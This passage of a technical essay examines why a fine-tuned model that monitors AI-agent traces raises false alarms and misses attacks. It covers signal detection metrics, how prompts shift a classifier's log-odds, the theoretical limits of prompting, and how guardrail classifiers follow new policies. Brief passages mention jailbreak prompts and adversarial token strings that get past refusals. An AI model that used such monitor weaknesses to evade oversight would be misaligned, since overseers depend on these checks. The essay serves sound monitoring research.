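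Del Rosario attributes the false alarms to a shortcut in this sense, since the model supposedly learned that any sequence of several actions is a threat. Del Rosario didn't test this explanation, which would involve changing one feature of harmless traces at a time, for example by splitting a job into more steps or renaming an action, and checking whether the verdicts change. The explanation also can't be complete, because the model labelled five harmless traces and six malicious ones only SUSPICIOUS.

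If the explanation is broadly right, adding more harmless examples of the kinds already in the corpus would mainly shift the prior. Adding harmless workflows with many steps would make the number of steps a poor guide to the label, so the model would have to learn something else. Del Rosario's proposed V5 dataset would do both, but the variety of its harmless traces may matter more than the even split.

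### Too little discrimination

The remaining possibility is that the model can't tell the traces apart. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, was developed for separating this kind of failure from a mere lean towards one answer. It describes a judge with two numbers. Sensitivity, written *d*′, measures how far apart the judge's evidence places harmful and harmless cases. The criterion, *c*, is how much evidence the judge requires before flagging. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use the standard formulas:

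*d*′ = *z*(TPR) − *z*(FPR)

*c* = −½ [*z*(TPR) + *z*(FPR)]

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes about 1.96. A *d*′ of 0 means that the judge does no better than chance, and a negative *c* means that it flags readily. Because *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%, Gupta and Tanwisuth add 0.5 to each count of flagged cases and 1 to each total. With the same adjustment, Del Rosario's counts give:

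| What counts as a flag | TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALICIOUS | 60% | 66.7% | −0.067 | −0.17 | −0.32 |
| MALICIOUS or SUSPICIOUS | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | −1.86 |

The criterion confirms that the model is biased towards flagging, but its sensitivity is more worrying. For comparison, the models in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study had an average *d*′ of about 2.4 on a different task, which was to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

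The area under the ROC curve summarizes all three labels in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious trace gets a more severe label than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Fifteen traces of each kind make 225 pairs. The malicious trace has the more severe label in 45 pairs (9 × 5) and the milder one in 60 (6 × 10), and the other 120 are ties. The area is therefore (45 + 120/2) / 225, or about 0.47, where 0.5 is chance. With so few traces, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.29 to 0.64. The model may have some weak ability to separate the traces, but there is no evidence of it in these labels.

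With the original prompt, the model labelled one test trace, a password-file attack, only SUSPICIOUS and called another, an emailed report, "data exfiltration". The enhanced prompt included worked examples nearly identical to both traces, with the correct labels, but the totals stayed the same.

A shifted prior can't explain this pattern on its own. If a model's only fault were too high a prior for attacks, it would raise many false alarms but miss very few attacks. Del Rosario's model raised many false alarms and also missed many attacks when only MALICIOUS counted as a flag. A shortcut could explain both errors if the feature that the model reacts to is about equally common in both kinds of trace. The shortcut would then be the cause of the lack of discrimination seen in the results.

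Changing the threshold or correcting for the prior leaves the ordering unchanged, so neither can repair it. A prompt that only made the model more lenient would fail for the same reason. If such a prompt cut the false positive rate to 5%, the true positive rate would also fall to about 5% at chance-level discrimination. The company with 10,000 workflows a day, 1% of them malicious, would then catch 5 attacks among about 500 alerts, which is no better than picking workflows at random. Better detectors can have a milder form of this problem. For example, the recall of one detector for email agents fell sharply at a higher threshold.

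The labels could make the model look worse than it is, because they reveal the ROC curve at only two thresholds and the curve may be better elsewhere. In every model that Cacioli tested, one of the two groups of answers had more widely spread scores than the other. If malicious traces have the wider spread, some of them may score far above every harmless trace, even though the two groups overlap heavily at lower scores. With a spread in the range that Cacioli found, a model with Del Rosario's rates could catch about 16% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. That would beat chance, but the company would still get about 30 false alarms for each real one. Finding out whether the model does this well would require the scores.

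The model may also contain the relevant information but fail to use it correctly in its answers. Laubrock tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Across six model families, the probes separated human from AI texts well, with a median *d*′ between 1.35 and 3.70 depending on the type of text, but the models' own answers were often near or below chance. A stronger lean toward one answer can't push results below chance, because it affects both kinds of text alike. The models that scored below chance must therefore have treated some evidence for one kind of text as evidence for the other. If Del Rosario's model is similar, the problem lies in how it uses the information it has about a trace to reach a verdict, which may be easier to change than a lack of information.

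### Which causes a prompt could address

A shifted prior is the most promising target for a prompt, because one sentence can supply the information the model lacks, which is the share of harmful cases in use. Laubrock tried this by telling models what share of the texts came from an AI. Models with only their original training shifted their log-odds by less than the stated share warranted, while most of those with further training as assistants shifted them by more. The log-odds therefore moved in the right direction, but a developer can't count on the size of the shift.

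Gupta and Tanwisuth's results also suggest that prompts shift a model's lean more effectively than they improve its discrimination. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight types of system prompt (standing instructions that come before a user's message), in vaguer and more explicit versions. The average criterion was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower with the refusal prompts in every model. The effect on sensitivity was smaller and varied between models. Making the instructions more explicit increased refusals but didn't reliably improve sensitivity.

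Even a pure lean might be too large for a prompt to correct. Lowering Del Rosario's false positive rate from 66.7% to 5% would require shifting the criterion by about 2.1, roughly eight times the average difference between the refusing and answering prompts. The comparison is loose because those prompts were tested on general-purpose models doing another task, and no prompt in that study was written to shift the criterion as far as possible.

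When a shortcut causes the false alarms, the prompt has to change how much a particular feature counts, not just advise leniency in general. For example, it could state that the word "bypass" is not evidence of an attack unless there is also a sign of unauthorised access. The developer therefore has to know what the shortcut is. The model must also have kept some other way of judging the case, because telling it to disregard a word doesn't by itself give it a better criterion.

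When discrimination is poor, a prompt can help only if it supplies missing information or gets the model to use information that it already has. This can happen in a general-purpose model. Jawad and colleagues found an optimised prompt for gpt-4o-mini that caught more attacks without raising more false alarms. Laubrock found that labelled examples could also improve discrimination. With 16 examples in the prompt, sensitivity rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on chat messages and 4 of 6 on textbook summaries, but two examples hardly helped. Del Rosario's enhanced prompt had two examples. It most directly corrected for bias by stating that most workflows are benign, which addresses a shifted prior, but the counts suggest that the model couldn't tell the traces apart.

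## How a prompt moves the verdict of a fine-tuned model

Whether a different prompt could have succeeded depends on how far the enhanced prompt shifted the model toward different labels and how much further the model had to shift before its labels changed. Del Rosario's third premise leaves out both amounts because it treats a prompt that changes no labels as having no effect.

### From the prompt to the label

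A language model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists, the activations, through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention updates each token's list with information from the tokens before it, drawing more on some than on others. Another component then processes each list separately. The model's weights determine how the layers work, but the activations also depend on the input, so a new sentence at the start of the prompt can change the activations of every token after it, including those in the case to be judged.

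The answer comes from the last layer's activations at the last position. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, give the standard formula. The model rescales these activations into a vector *h* and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, which produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. If each label is a single token, the log-odds of "malicious" against "benign" are the difference between two of these scores:

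log-odds = *h* · (*w*₁ − *w*₂)

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the matrix's rows for "malicious" and "benign". Both are part of the model's weights, so a prompt can change only *h*. The label changes only if the new *h* shifts the log-odds by more than the margin.

Suppose a fine-tuned model assigns log-odds of 4 to "malicious" for a harmless trace. The developer adds an instruction that lowers the log-odds by 1.5 and two worked examples that lower them by 0.5 each.

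| Prompt | Log-odds | Probability of "malicious" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.0 | 0.98 | malicious |
| With the instruction | 2.5 | 0.92 | malicious |
| With one example as well | 2.0 | 0.88 | malicious |
| With both examples | 1.5 | 0.82 | malicious |

The prompt cut the odds of "malicious" from about 55 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1, a large effect, but the label did not change. At a temperature of 1, the prompt would raise the share of sampled answers that are "benign" from 2% to 18%. At Del Rosario's setting of 0.1, only about three in ten million answers would be "benign" even with the prompt.

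Starting log-odds of 4 may be too low for a fine-tuned classifier. The usual training loss for a labelled example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives the correct label. With two labels, this loss pushes the log-odds towards the correct label in proportion to 1 − *p*. The push shrinks as the model becomes more confident but never reaches zero, so repeated passes over the same examples tend to keep raising the log-odds of the correct label. Del Rosario's last two training rounds may have repeated their examples 36 and 133 times. If a false alarm starts at log-odds of 9, the prompt in the table leaves the probability of "malicious" at 0.9985.

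The table also relies on the effects of instructions and examples being additive, which is doubtful. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) had seven models sort software requirements into categories. On the larger of their datasets, four of the models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, did best with roughly 5 to 20 examples and got gradually worse with more.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers a more realistic rule for how examples accumulate. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and two models of similar size, behaviour followed an S-shaped curve in *N*^(1−α), where *N* is the number of examples and α measures how quickly their returns diminish. If the curve is the standard logistic one, the log-odds follow a simple formula:

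log-odds after *N* examples = starting log-odds − *g* × *N*^(1−α)

The constant *g* is the effect of the first example. In the worked case, the instruction leaves log-odds of 2.5, and two examples lower them by 1 in total. If every example had the same effect, the sixth would change the label. Changing it would take 13 examples with α at 0.5, and 196 with α at 0.8. These values of α are only illustrations, but they show how two examples can have a measurable effect and still be far too few to change the label.

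The same study found that steering (adding a chosen vector to the model's activations) shifts the whole curve. The number of examples a model needs therefore depends on where it starts, and fine-tuning plausibly changes that starting point too.

### Which task the model infers

Prompts can also have abrupt effects. A model trained on varied text has learned many tasks, and the prompt helps determine which of them it performs. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe an ideal version of this process as Bayesian inference:

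P(label) = sum over all tasks of P(task, given the prompt) × P(label, given the task)

Kotha and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning biases a model towards its newest task, which could cause trouble even though the older abilities remain. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) write in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* that the evidence for this hypothesis came from synthetic data and small models.

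This made-up example illustrates what the hypothesis implies for a prompt. Suppose a model can judge a harmless trace using either of two tasks. "Label it as in the security training" gives a 0.98 probability of "malicious", and "apply the written policy" gives 0.10. Fine-tuning has left 99.9% of the weight on the first task. The table shows what happens as the prompt supplies stronger evidence for the second.

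| Strength of the prompt's evidence for the written policy | Weight on the written policy | Probability of "malicious" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.98 | 3.8 |
| 20 to 1 | 2% | 0.96 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 50% | 0.54 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 to 1 | 91% | 0.18 | −1.5 |

Evidence of 20 to 1 lowers the log-odds by only 0.6, but evidence of 10,000 to 1 lowers them by another 4.8 and changes the label. Someone who tested only the weaker evidence might conclude that prompts barely affect this model. If fine-tuned classifiers work this way, even a careful measurement of a weak prompt's effect is of little use for predicting the effect of a strong one.

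Sun and colleagues tested the hypothesis on larger models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, which they had trained on a series of language tasks. Training on later tasks had damaged performance on earlier ones. For example, when asked whether one sentence followed from another, one model output "Health and Wellness", a topic label from a different task in the series.

The researchers first gave the model the opening part of a correct explanation and let it finish the rest. Llama 2 13B regained its old accuracy when given 30% of the explanation on one task and 40% on another. This is weak evidence that the ability had survived, because by the researchers' own analysis, anything beyond the first 20% reveals information about the answer.

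Their other test is more informative. For each task, they took 100 questions that a model had answered correctly before the later training and wrongly after it. A search algorithm then looked for a meaningless string of tokens that would restore the correct answer when added to the instruction. It succeeded on more than 90% of the questions, and on all of them for Mistral on one task.

So text alone can reverse many errors that fine-tuning introduced. But the search found a separate string for each question, and its target was the correct answer or the start of a correct explanation. A developer who wants fewer false alarms needs one prompt for all cases and doesn't know the answers in advance. A search this powerful might also find strings that produce wrong answers. If so, its success would be stronger evidence of how easily inputs can change a model's answers than of what the model had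 retained.

### What theory rules out

If some text can always be found that changes a given answer, it is natural to ask whether any prompt can make a fixed model do any task. The best-known argument that it can't is by Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*. They analysed what happens to attention when a developer puts extra material, a prefix, in front of the content. In a single layer, the prefix takes some attention away from the content but takes it from every part in the same proportion:

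new attention to a token = old attention × (1 − share taken by the prefix)

Suppose one token in a trace gives 60% of its attention to an upload and 20% to the upload's destination. If a prefix takes half of all the attention, these fall to 30% and 10%. The upload still gets three times as much as the destination, and no prefix can change that ratio in that layer, though fine-tuning can. The layer's output becomes a blend of the old output and a contribution from the prefix. If the prefix is one token long, its contribution points in a fixed direction.

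Petrov and colleagues showed the consequences in very small models. They trained one to sort digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Further training taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but the best prefix they could find for that task had 0% accuracy. Another model, trained on four tasks, got each right about a quarter of the time when nothing indicated which to perform, but a suitable prefix raised its accuracy on any chosen task to at least 90%. Prefixes could even combine two known tasks, sorting a list and then adding one to each number, with 93% accuracy. Prefixes failed at a counting task that needed new skills, though a low-rank adapter with the same number of adjustable values reached 92%.

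The prefixes in these experiments were lists of freely chosen numbers inserted at every layer, which is a more powerful tool than text. Whatever such a prefix can't do, a text prompt in the same position can't do either. The result has several limits, however:

- It is exact only within one layer and for unchanged content. A prefix alters the activations that reach the next layer and can therefore change the ratios there, although in a more restricted way than fine-tuning can.
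- It doesn't necessarily apply to text placed after the content. Del Rosario's closing instruction, to choose a label and explain it, came after the trace.
- The experiments used toy models, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits hold for large ones. In later work, they showed that for some specially chosen weights, prefixes can make a model approximate any function from one sequence to another.

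*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed attention patterns considerably in full language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more. This is compatible with the proof, because a long prefix takes a lot of attention from the content, which changes the overall pattern even if the ratios within the content stay the same.

The proof still leaves room for a prompt to correct a classifier's shifted prior. That correction subtracts the same amount from the log-odds of every case, which a push in a fixed direction could roughly do. Overcoming a shortcut is harder. If fine-tuning taught the model to attend to the number of actions and little else, a prompt would have to act through later layers or reactivate some other way of judging traces.

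Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the Bayesian account. For an ideal predictor, a long enough text prompt can produce the best possible performance on any single task that had a nonzero probability in training. Prompting can fail if the task is substantially new or is a mixture of tasks. They trained small networks to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. Prompting could adapt the networks to one coin that lands heads 20% of the time, but not to an even mixture of a 20% coin and an 80% coin, because after a long run of flips the network predicts as if all of them came from one particular coin. Changing the weights worked in both cases. A false-alarm policy is a single task, and a model that could follow written policies before fine-tuning was probably trained on something like it. In practice, it may be harder to make the prompt long enough, since a task with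 a tiny remaining probability needs a lot of evidence.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that very short text prompts do little to help with long answers, and that very long ones can make a model give the same answer to different questions. Both proofs require long answers, so they don't cover a classifier that outputs one word. The paper also includes a proof for answers of limited length that, for almost any set of questions, there is a model that a prompt can steer to any chosen set of answers. That model needs weights designed for those questions, so the result doesn't show what a given classifier can do.

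Yu and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a working prompt of reasonable length exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This is a worst-case result, and practical searches often find good prompts. But one failed attempt doesn't show that prompting can't correct a model, and no efficient general method is known for showing it.

Soft prompts, which consist of arbitrary vectors instead of words, can do much more than text prompts. Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that suitable soft prompts can make even a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights approximate a broad class of functions. A developer with access to the model could therefore try a soft prompt before retraining, though Genewein and colleagues found that soft prompts failed on the mixture of coins too.

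### Examples that contradict pretraining

Experiments with deliberately wrong labels measure how much the examples in a prompt can change a real model's answers. The researcher fills the prompt with examples such as glowing reviews labelled "negative", then asks about a new review. The researcher measures accuracy against the true labels, so a model that ignores the examples stays accurate, and one that always follows them scores 0%. This is a harder test than reducing false alarms, because the model has to reverse every judgment and can't succeed by favouring one label. The habits that the examples must override mostly come from pretraining, the original training on general text, in which the model learned what words like "negative" mean.

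In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues gave models 16 examples per label on six two-label tasks. When they flipped all the example labels, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the examples. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, and that of smaller models hardly changed. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) also found that flipped examples affect larger models more, whether or not the models were trained to follow instructions.

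More examples help, but perhaps only up to a point. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth's *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models of up to 70 billion weights learned flipped labels better than chance, but their performance levelled off well below what they achieved with normal labels, even when the examples filled the whole input. Later models accept much longer inputs, and Agarwal and colleagues' *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) found that hundreds of examples could override biases that a few examples left in place.

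Small models are the most relevant here, because Del Rosario's has 8 billion weights. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights and concluded that they can't learn inverted labels at all. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero for every model and task. But the formula for this rate counts a prediction only if it matches both the true label and the inverted label. These two always differ, even in the tasks with three or four labels, so the rate would be zero however the models behaved.

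The same paper's accuracy figures are more useful. The table shows results for some of the models on SST-2, a set of reviews to label as positive or negative.

| Model | No examples | 1 inverted example | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 90.5% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90.4% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 84.2% | 87.3% | 87.0% | 80.7% | 60.9% |
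| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 89.6% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 94.1% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |

With eight examples, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the inverted label 62.6% of the time. This is far from perfect but better than guessing, which contradicts the claim that such models can't override what they learned. Del Rosario's model is derived from Llama 3.1 8B, and its enhanced prompt had two examples. With two examples, every model in the table stayed above 75% accuracy.

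To see how incorrect examples take effect, Halawi and colleagues read off models' answers after each layer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and incorrect examples, but past a certain layer it began to fall with incorrect ones. Much of this drop came from a few attention components in late layers that copied labels from the examples. Removing five of these components from one model shrank the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect examples by an average of 39% across 14 datasets. In these models, then, the incorrect examples worked largely by adding support for the wrong label late in a calculation that had been favouring the right one, much as the margin account describes.

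Instructions, like examples, can fail to change a model's output. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, told Qwen3.5 models to output the opposite of a text's sentiment. On texts that the models could classify correctly, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion weights, failed to follow the instruction more than 93% of the time. The largest, with 27 billion, failed less than 9% of the time.

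In the middle of the range, wording mattered a lot. On one dataset of financial news, the model with 9 billion weights ignored the instruction 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across three wordings. It must therefore have ignored one wording less than 10% of the time and another more than 80%. For a model of about the size that Del Rosario used, results from a single wording can be a poor guide to what instructions can achieve.

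### Habits that fine-tuning adds

Much less is known about whether prompting can override behavior learned in fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, the same models after fine-tuning on many tasks written as instructions. When every example label was flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM's never fell clearly below chance. Fine-tuning had made the models less responsive to contradictory examples, although it was meant to make them follow instructions. Instruction training doesn't necessarily have this effect, since text-davinci-002, which followed flipped examples so well, had also received it.

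However, Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar". The smallest version gained 9.6 percentage points. For a classifier that leans towards the word MALICIOUS, this suggests combining new examples with neutral label names, which don't have the associations that the model learned for that word in training.

Sun and colleagues found a possible reason why fine-tuned models resist prompts. They estimated how much each part of the input contributed to a model's explanations. After the model was trained on later tasks, its incorrect explanations generally depended less on the instruction than its correct ones did. If a model depends less on the instruction, a better instruction will have less effect, even if the model still has the ability required.

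However, some prompts do override fine-tuned behaviour. Companies fine-tune chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and attackers regularly find prompts that get past the refusals. Petrov and colleagues take this as a sign that such training masks unwanted abilities without removing them. A classifier's false alarms could likewise mask an intact ability to recognise harmless traces. But these attacks often rely on automated searches for odd strings of tokens, like the ones in Sun's experiment. They are evidence that text can override a fine-tuned habit, but weaker evidence that clear instructions from a developer will be enough.

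How a model is fine-tuned may also affect how well it uses examples later. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) compared prompting alone with fine-tuning on a task whose "Yes" and "No" answers the researchers had swapped. Prompting alone performed very poorly, and fine-tuning did significantly better, especially when the training prompts contained examples. Training on such prompts gives a model practice in using examples to work out the answer. A classifier trained with one fixed prompt doesn't get this practice, because wording that is identical in every training case can't help it predict which label is correct.

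## When fine-tuned classifiers follow new instructions and when they ignore them

Some fine-tuned classifiers ignore new instructions, but others can apply policies that were not in their training data. This seems to depend largely on whether the instructions varied during training and whether the correct label changed with them.

### Judges trained on a fixed template

Huang and colleagues tested JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, four fine-tuned judges from 2023 with 7 or 13 billion weights each. Their developers had trained them to compare two answers to a question, to grade a single answer or, in Auto-J's case, to do both. The team tried two standard ways of improving a prompt. They either added two to four worked examples, drawn at random from the training data, or asked for an explanation before the verdict. The table shows accuracy on PandaLM's test set, with two general-purpose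 models of the time for comparison.

| Model | Plain prompt | With examples | Told to explain first |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 68.2% | 41.1% | 68.0% |
| PandaLM | 69.0% | 69.0% | 68.0% |
| Auto-J | 72.2% | 68.4% | explains first by default |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4% | 70.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 | 75.8% | 64.9% | 77.1% |

Adding examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test set from 82.4% to 68.6%. When asked to explain first, JudgeLM and PandaLM still answered in the output format from their training, so we can't tell from their nearly unchanged scores in the last column whether reasoning would have helped them.

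Huang and colleagues conclude that prompt engineering helps general-purpose models but not fine-tuned judges. Their figures support this for explanations but only partly for examples, because GPT-4 also lost about 11 points when given examples. JudgeLM lost 27 points when examples were added, which doesn't fit the idea that fine-tuned models ignore their prompts. PandaLM's accuracy stayed at 69.0%, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 61.0 to 59.4, so some of its verdicts must have changed.

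In another experiment, the team told Auto-J and Prometheus to judge one quality, such as factual accuracy or toxicity. The scores were about the same as with the judges' original prompts, which the team took as a sign that both models had lost the general ability to understand instructions. However, the team searched for the best grading threshold on these tests. If they repeated the search for each prompt, it would have cancelled out any change in how lenient the judges were. On SALAD-Bench, a safety test that needs no threshold because the judge picks the better of two responses, the adapted prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%.

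The team's explanation is that training on one task with a fixed template had turned the judges into "task-specific classifiers". To test this, the team trained three models on JudgeLM's data. The first wrote its verdict as text, the second was the same language model with a separate classification layer, and the third was a much smaller model of a type that can't write text. All three were about 81% to 82% accurate and agreed with each other far more than with GPT-4, so the ability to use language had added almost nothing.

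This is good evidence that the training data determined the verdicts. It's weaker evidence that the fixed template made the judges ignore their prompts, because the team didn't train any judge on varied templates for comparison. Later work on safety classifiers comes closer to making that comparison.

### Training a classifier to depend on its prompt

Inan and colleagues wanted Llama Guard to consider only the categories of harm listed in its prompt, so they altered its training examples in two ways. In some, they removed categories from the prompt that the text didn't violate and kept the label. In others, they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe". For example, a request for help buying an illegal gun is unsafe if the prompt includes a weapons category and safe if it doesn't. They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model couldn't memorise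 them.

The second change makes ignoring the prompt costly. Suppose that a share *q* of the training cases come in pairs with the same text but opposite labels. A classifier that ignores the prompt gives both members of a pair the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong:

best possible accuracy when ignoring the prompt = 1 − *q*/2

With a fixed template, *q* is zero, and a classifier can reach perfect training accuracy without using its instructions. If 40% of cases come in pairs, a classifier that ignores its instructions can reach at most 80%.

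The team then tested Llama Guard on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which uses different categories. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a classifier that ranks every harmful case above every harmless one.

| Classifier and prompt | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with its own categories | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with descriptions and 2–4 examples per category | 0.872 |
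| OpenAI's own moderation tool | 0.856 |

This measure depends only on how the classifier ranks the texts, so a prompt that lowered every score equally wouldn't change it. The prompts must therefore have made Llama Guard better at separating harmful texts from harmless ones, although only slightly. The safe examples in the prompt were hard negatives, which are harmless texts that resemble harmful ones. A developer trying to reduce false alarms would probably choose the same kind. We can't tell from this measure whether the false positive rate at Llama Guard's usual threshold rose or fell.

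Llama Guard also shows that fine-tuning can make a model easier to instruct. The original Llama 2 model produced only malformed answers when given the same classification task. After fine-tuning, it could apply a set of categories that it had not been trained on.

The two gpt-oss-safeguard models are versions of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, fine-tuned to reason from a written policy before they label a text (*Technical Report*, 2025). In an internal test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the labels were right under all of them.

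| Model | Correct under every policy |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |

Fine-tuning made both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard better at following policies, and even the smaller one matched a much more capable general model. The report doesn't separate false alarms from missed violations, so the gain could come from fewer of either. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat gpt-oss-safeguard. For a developer with one stable policy and plenty of labels, a model that follows instructions well may be less useful than one trained directly on the task.

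The same training seems to have weakened other kinds of instruction following. In one test, a system message told the model never to output a certain phrase, and a user tried to trick it into saying it. The larger model avoided the phrase 91% of the time before the safeguard training and 81% afterwards. OpenAI doesn't know why. Training can evidently make a classifier follow one kind of instruction better and another kind worse, so a general test of instruction following may not predict how well a classifier will apply a policy.

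### Forty thousand policies

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) varied the instructions much more widely than Inan's team had. They wrote about 500 rules by hand and used language models to expand them to 5,000. They then combined and rephrased these into 40,000 policies, each with a simulated conversation between a user and a chatbot. Many of the rules, such as "Do not give discounts", have nothing to do with safety as most guardrails define it. The test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations and uses none of the training rules.

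The team trained copies of the same model, Qwen3-4B, on different data. "Safety data" means four existing datasets on harmful content, which the team converted into a policy format with far fewer distinct policies. WildGuard is a test of ordinary safety categories.

| Training data | F1 on WildGuard | F1 on new rules (DynaBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| 40,000 safety examples | 79.6 | 33.3 |
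| 40,000 examples with varied policies | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| 40,000 examples, half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| 80,000 examples, half of each | 74.5 | 71.8 |

The second and third rows give the most direct support for the idea that varied instructions keep a classifier responsive, because they use the same model and the same amount of data. Safety training nearly doubled the score on familiar harms but barely improved it on new rules. The last row has as many varied-policy examples as the third, and adding 40,000 safety examples to them lowered the score on new rules by 3.6 points. However, the varied training data also resemble the test in other ways, such as policy length and conversation style, so familiarity probably accounts for some of the gain.

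Other guardrails did poorly on DynaBench. WildGuard's classifier had an F1 of 20.9, and Llama Guard 3, a later version of Llama Guard, had an F1 of 13.1. Qwen3-8B scored 60.7 without any guardrail training, and DynaGuard-8B, the version Hoover and colleagues trained, scored 73.1. Llama Guard's training had varied which of its six categories appeared, which seems to have prepared it for other lists of harms but not for rules about discounts. The low F1 scores probably reflect missed violations rather than false alarms, since a model trained to spot harm is unlikely to flag a polite conversation about prices.

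### Deleting only the violated rule

A classifier that does well on new rules may still not base its verdict on the right rule. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this by taking conversations that violated a policy and deleting only the broken rules from the policy. The correct verdict on the same conversation then becomes "safe".

| Model | F1 with the full policy | Switched to "safe" after the deletion |
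|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9 | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 55.1 | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6 | 36% |

Qwen3-4B's 64% may overstate how well it follows new instructions. Its low F1 means it did badly with the full policy, and if it already labelled many violations "safe", some of its apparently correct answers may just be its default. The other two models offer a better comparison because their F1 scores are nearly equal. The reasoning model, which had no guardrail training, stopped flagging the content in 82% of cases, compared with only 36% for the specialised guardrail.

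DynaGuard uses its prompt to some extent. When the researchers removed the entire policy, all three models labelled almost everything safe, and their F1 scores fell below 6. DynaGuard apparently needs some policy to flag anything, but once it has one, the content of the conversation often matters more than which rules are present. In a related test, changing the order of the rules, which doesn't change what the policy forbids, cut DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

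Li, Zhao and Xiao conclude that training on policies had eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about them, which would seriously undermine the idea that varied instructions keep a classifier responsive. Their experiment doesn't establish that conclusion. They didn't test Qwen3-8B, the model DynaGuard-8B was trained from, so we don't know how it behaved before guardrail training. They also describe DynaGuard as a guardrail that doesn't reason, although it can answer with or without reasoning, and reasoning alone raised Qwen3-4B's figure by 18 points. They were also presenting a rival guardrail, LPG, which gave them a reason to look for weaknesses in existing ones.

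Still, the gap between 82% and 36% is large. A developer might remove a rule, as the researchers did, because it causes false alarms. With DynaGuard, many of those alarms would continue.

### The same content under opposite policies

One possible explanation is that DynaGuard's training data included many policies but rarely paired the same conversation with policies that gave it different labels. The team generated each conversation to fit a particular policy, so a conversation in which a chatbot offers a discount would usually appear with a policy that forbids discounts. A model can do well on such data by recognising the kind of behaviour that policies tend to forbid. Ordinary safety data, in which the content usually determines the label, also made up half of DynaGuard's final training mix.

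Llama Guard's training included the missing case, because Inan's team removed the violated categories and changed the label to "safe". That task is nearly the same as the deletion test that Li, Zhao and Xiao later used. If this explanation is right, Llama Guard should do better than DynaGuard on that test, at least for Llama Guard's own six categories.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies image moderation when different policies call for different decisions on the same image. For example, a medical website may allow nudity that a family website blocks. The benchmark has 265 images, each paired with an average of between seven and eight policies. Its main score gives credit only if a model blocks an image under a policy that forbids it and passes the same image under a policy that allows it. A classifier that always blocks or always passes therefore scores zero.

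| Model | F1 | Score for getting both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
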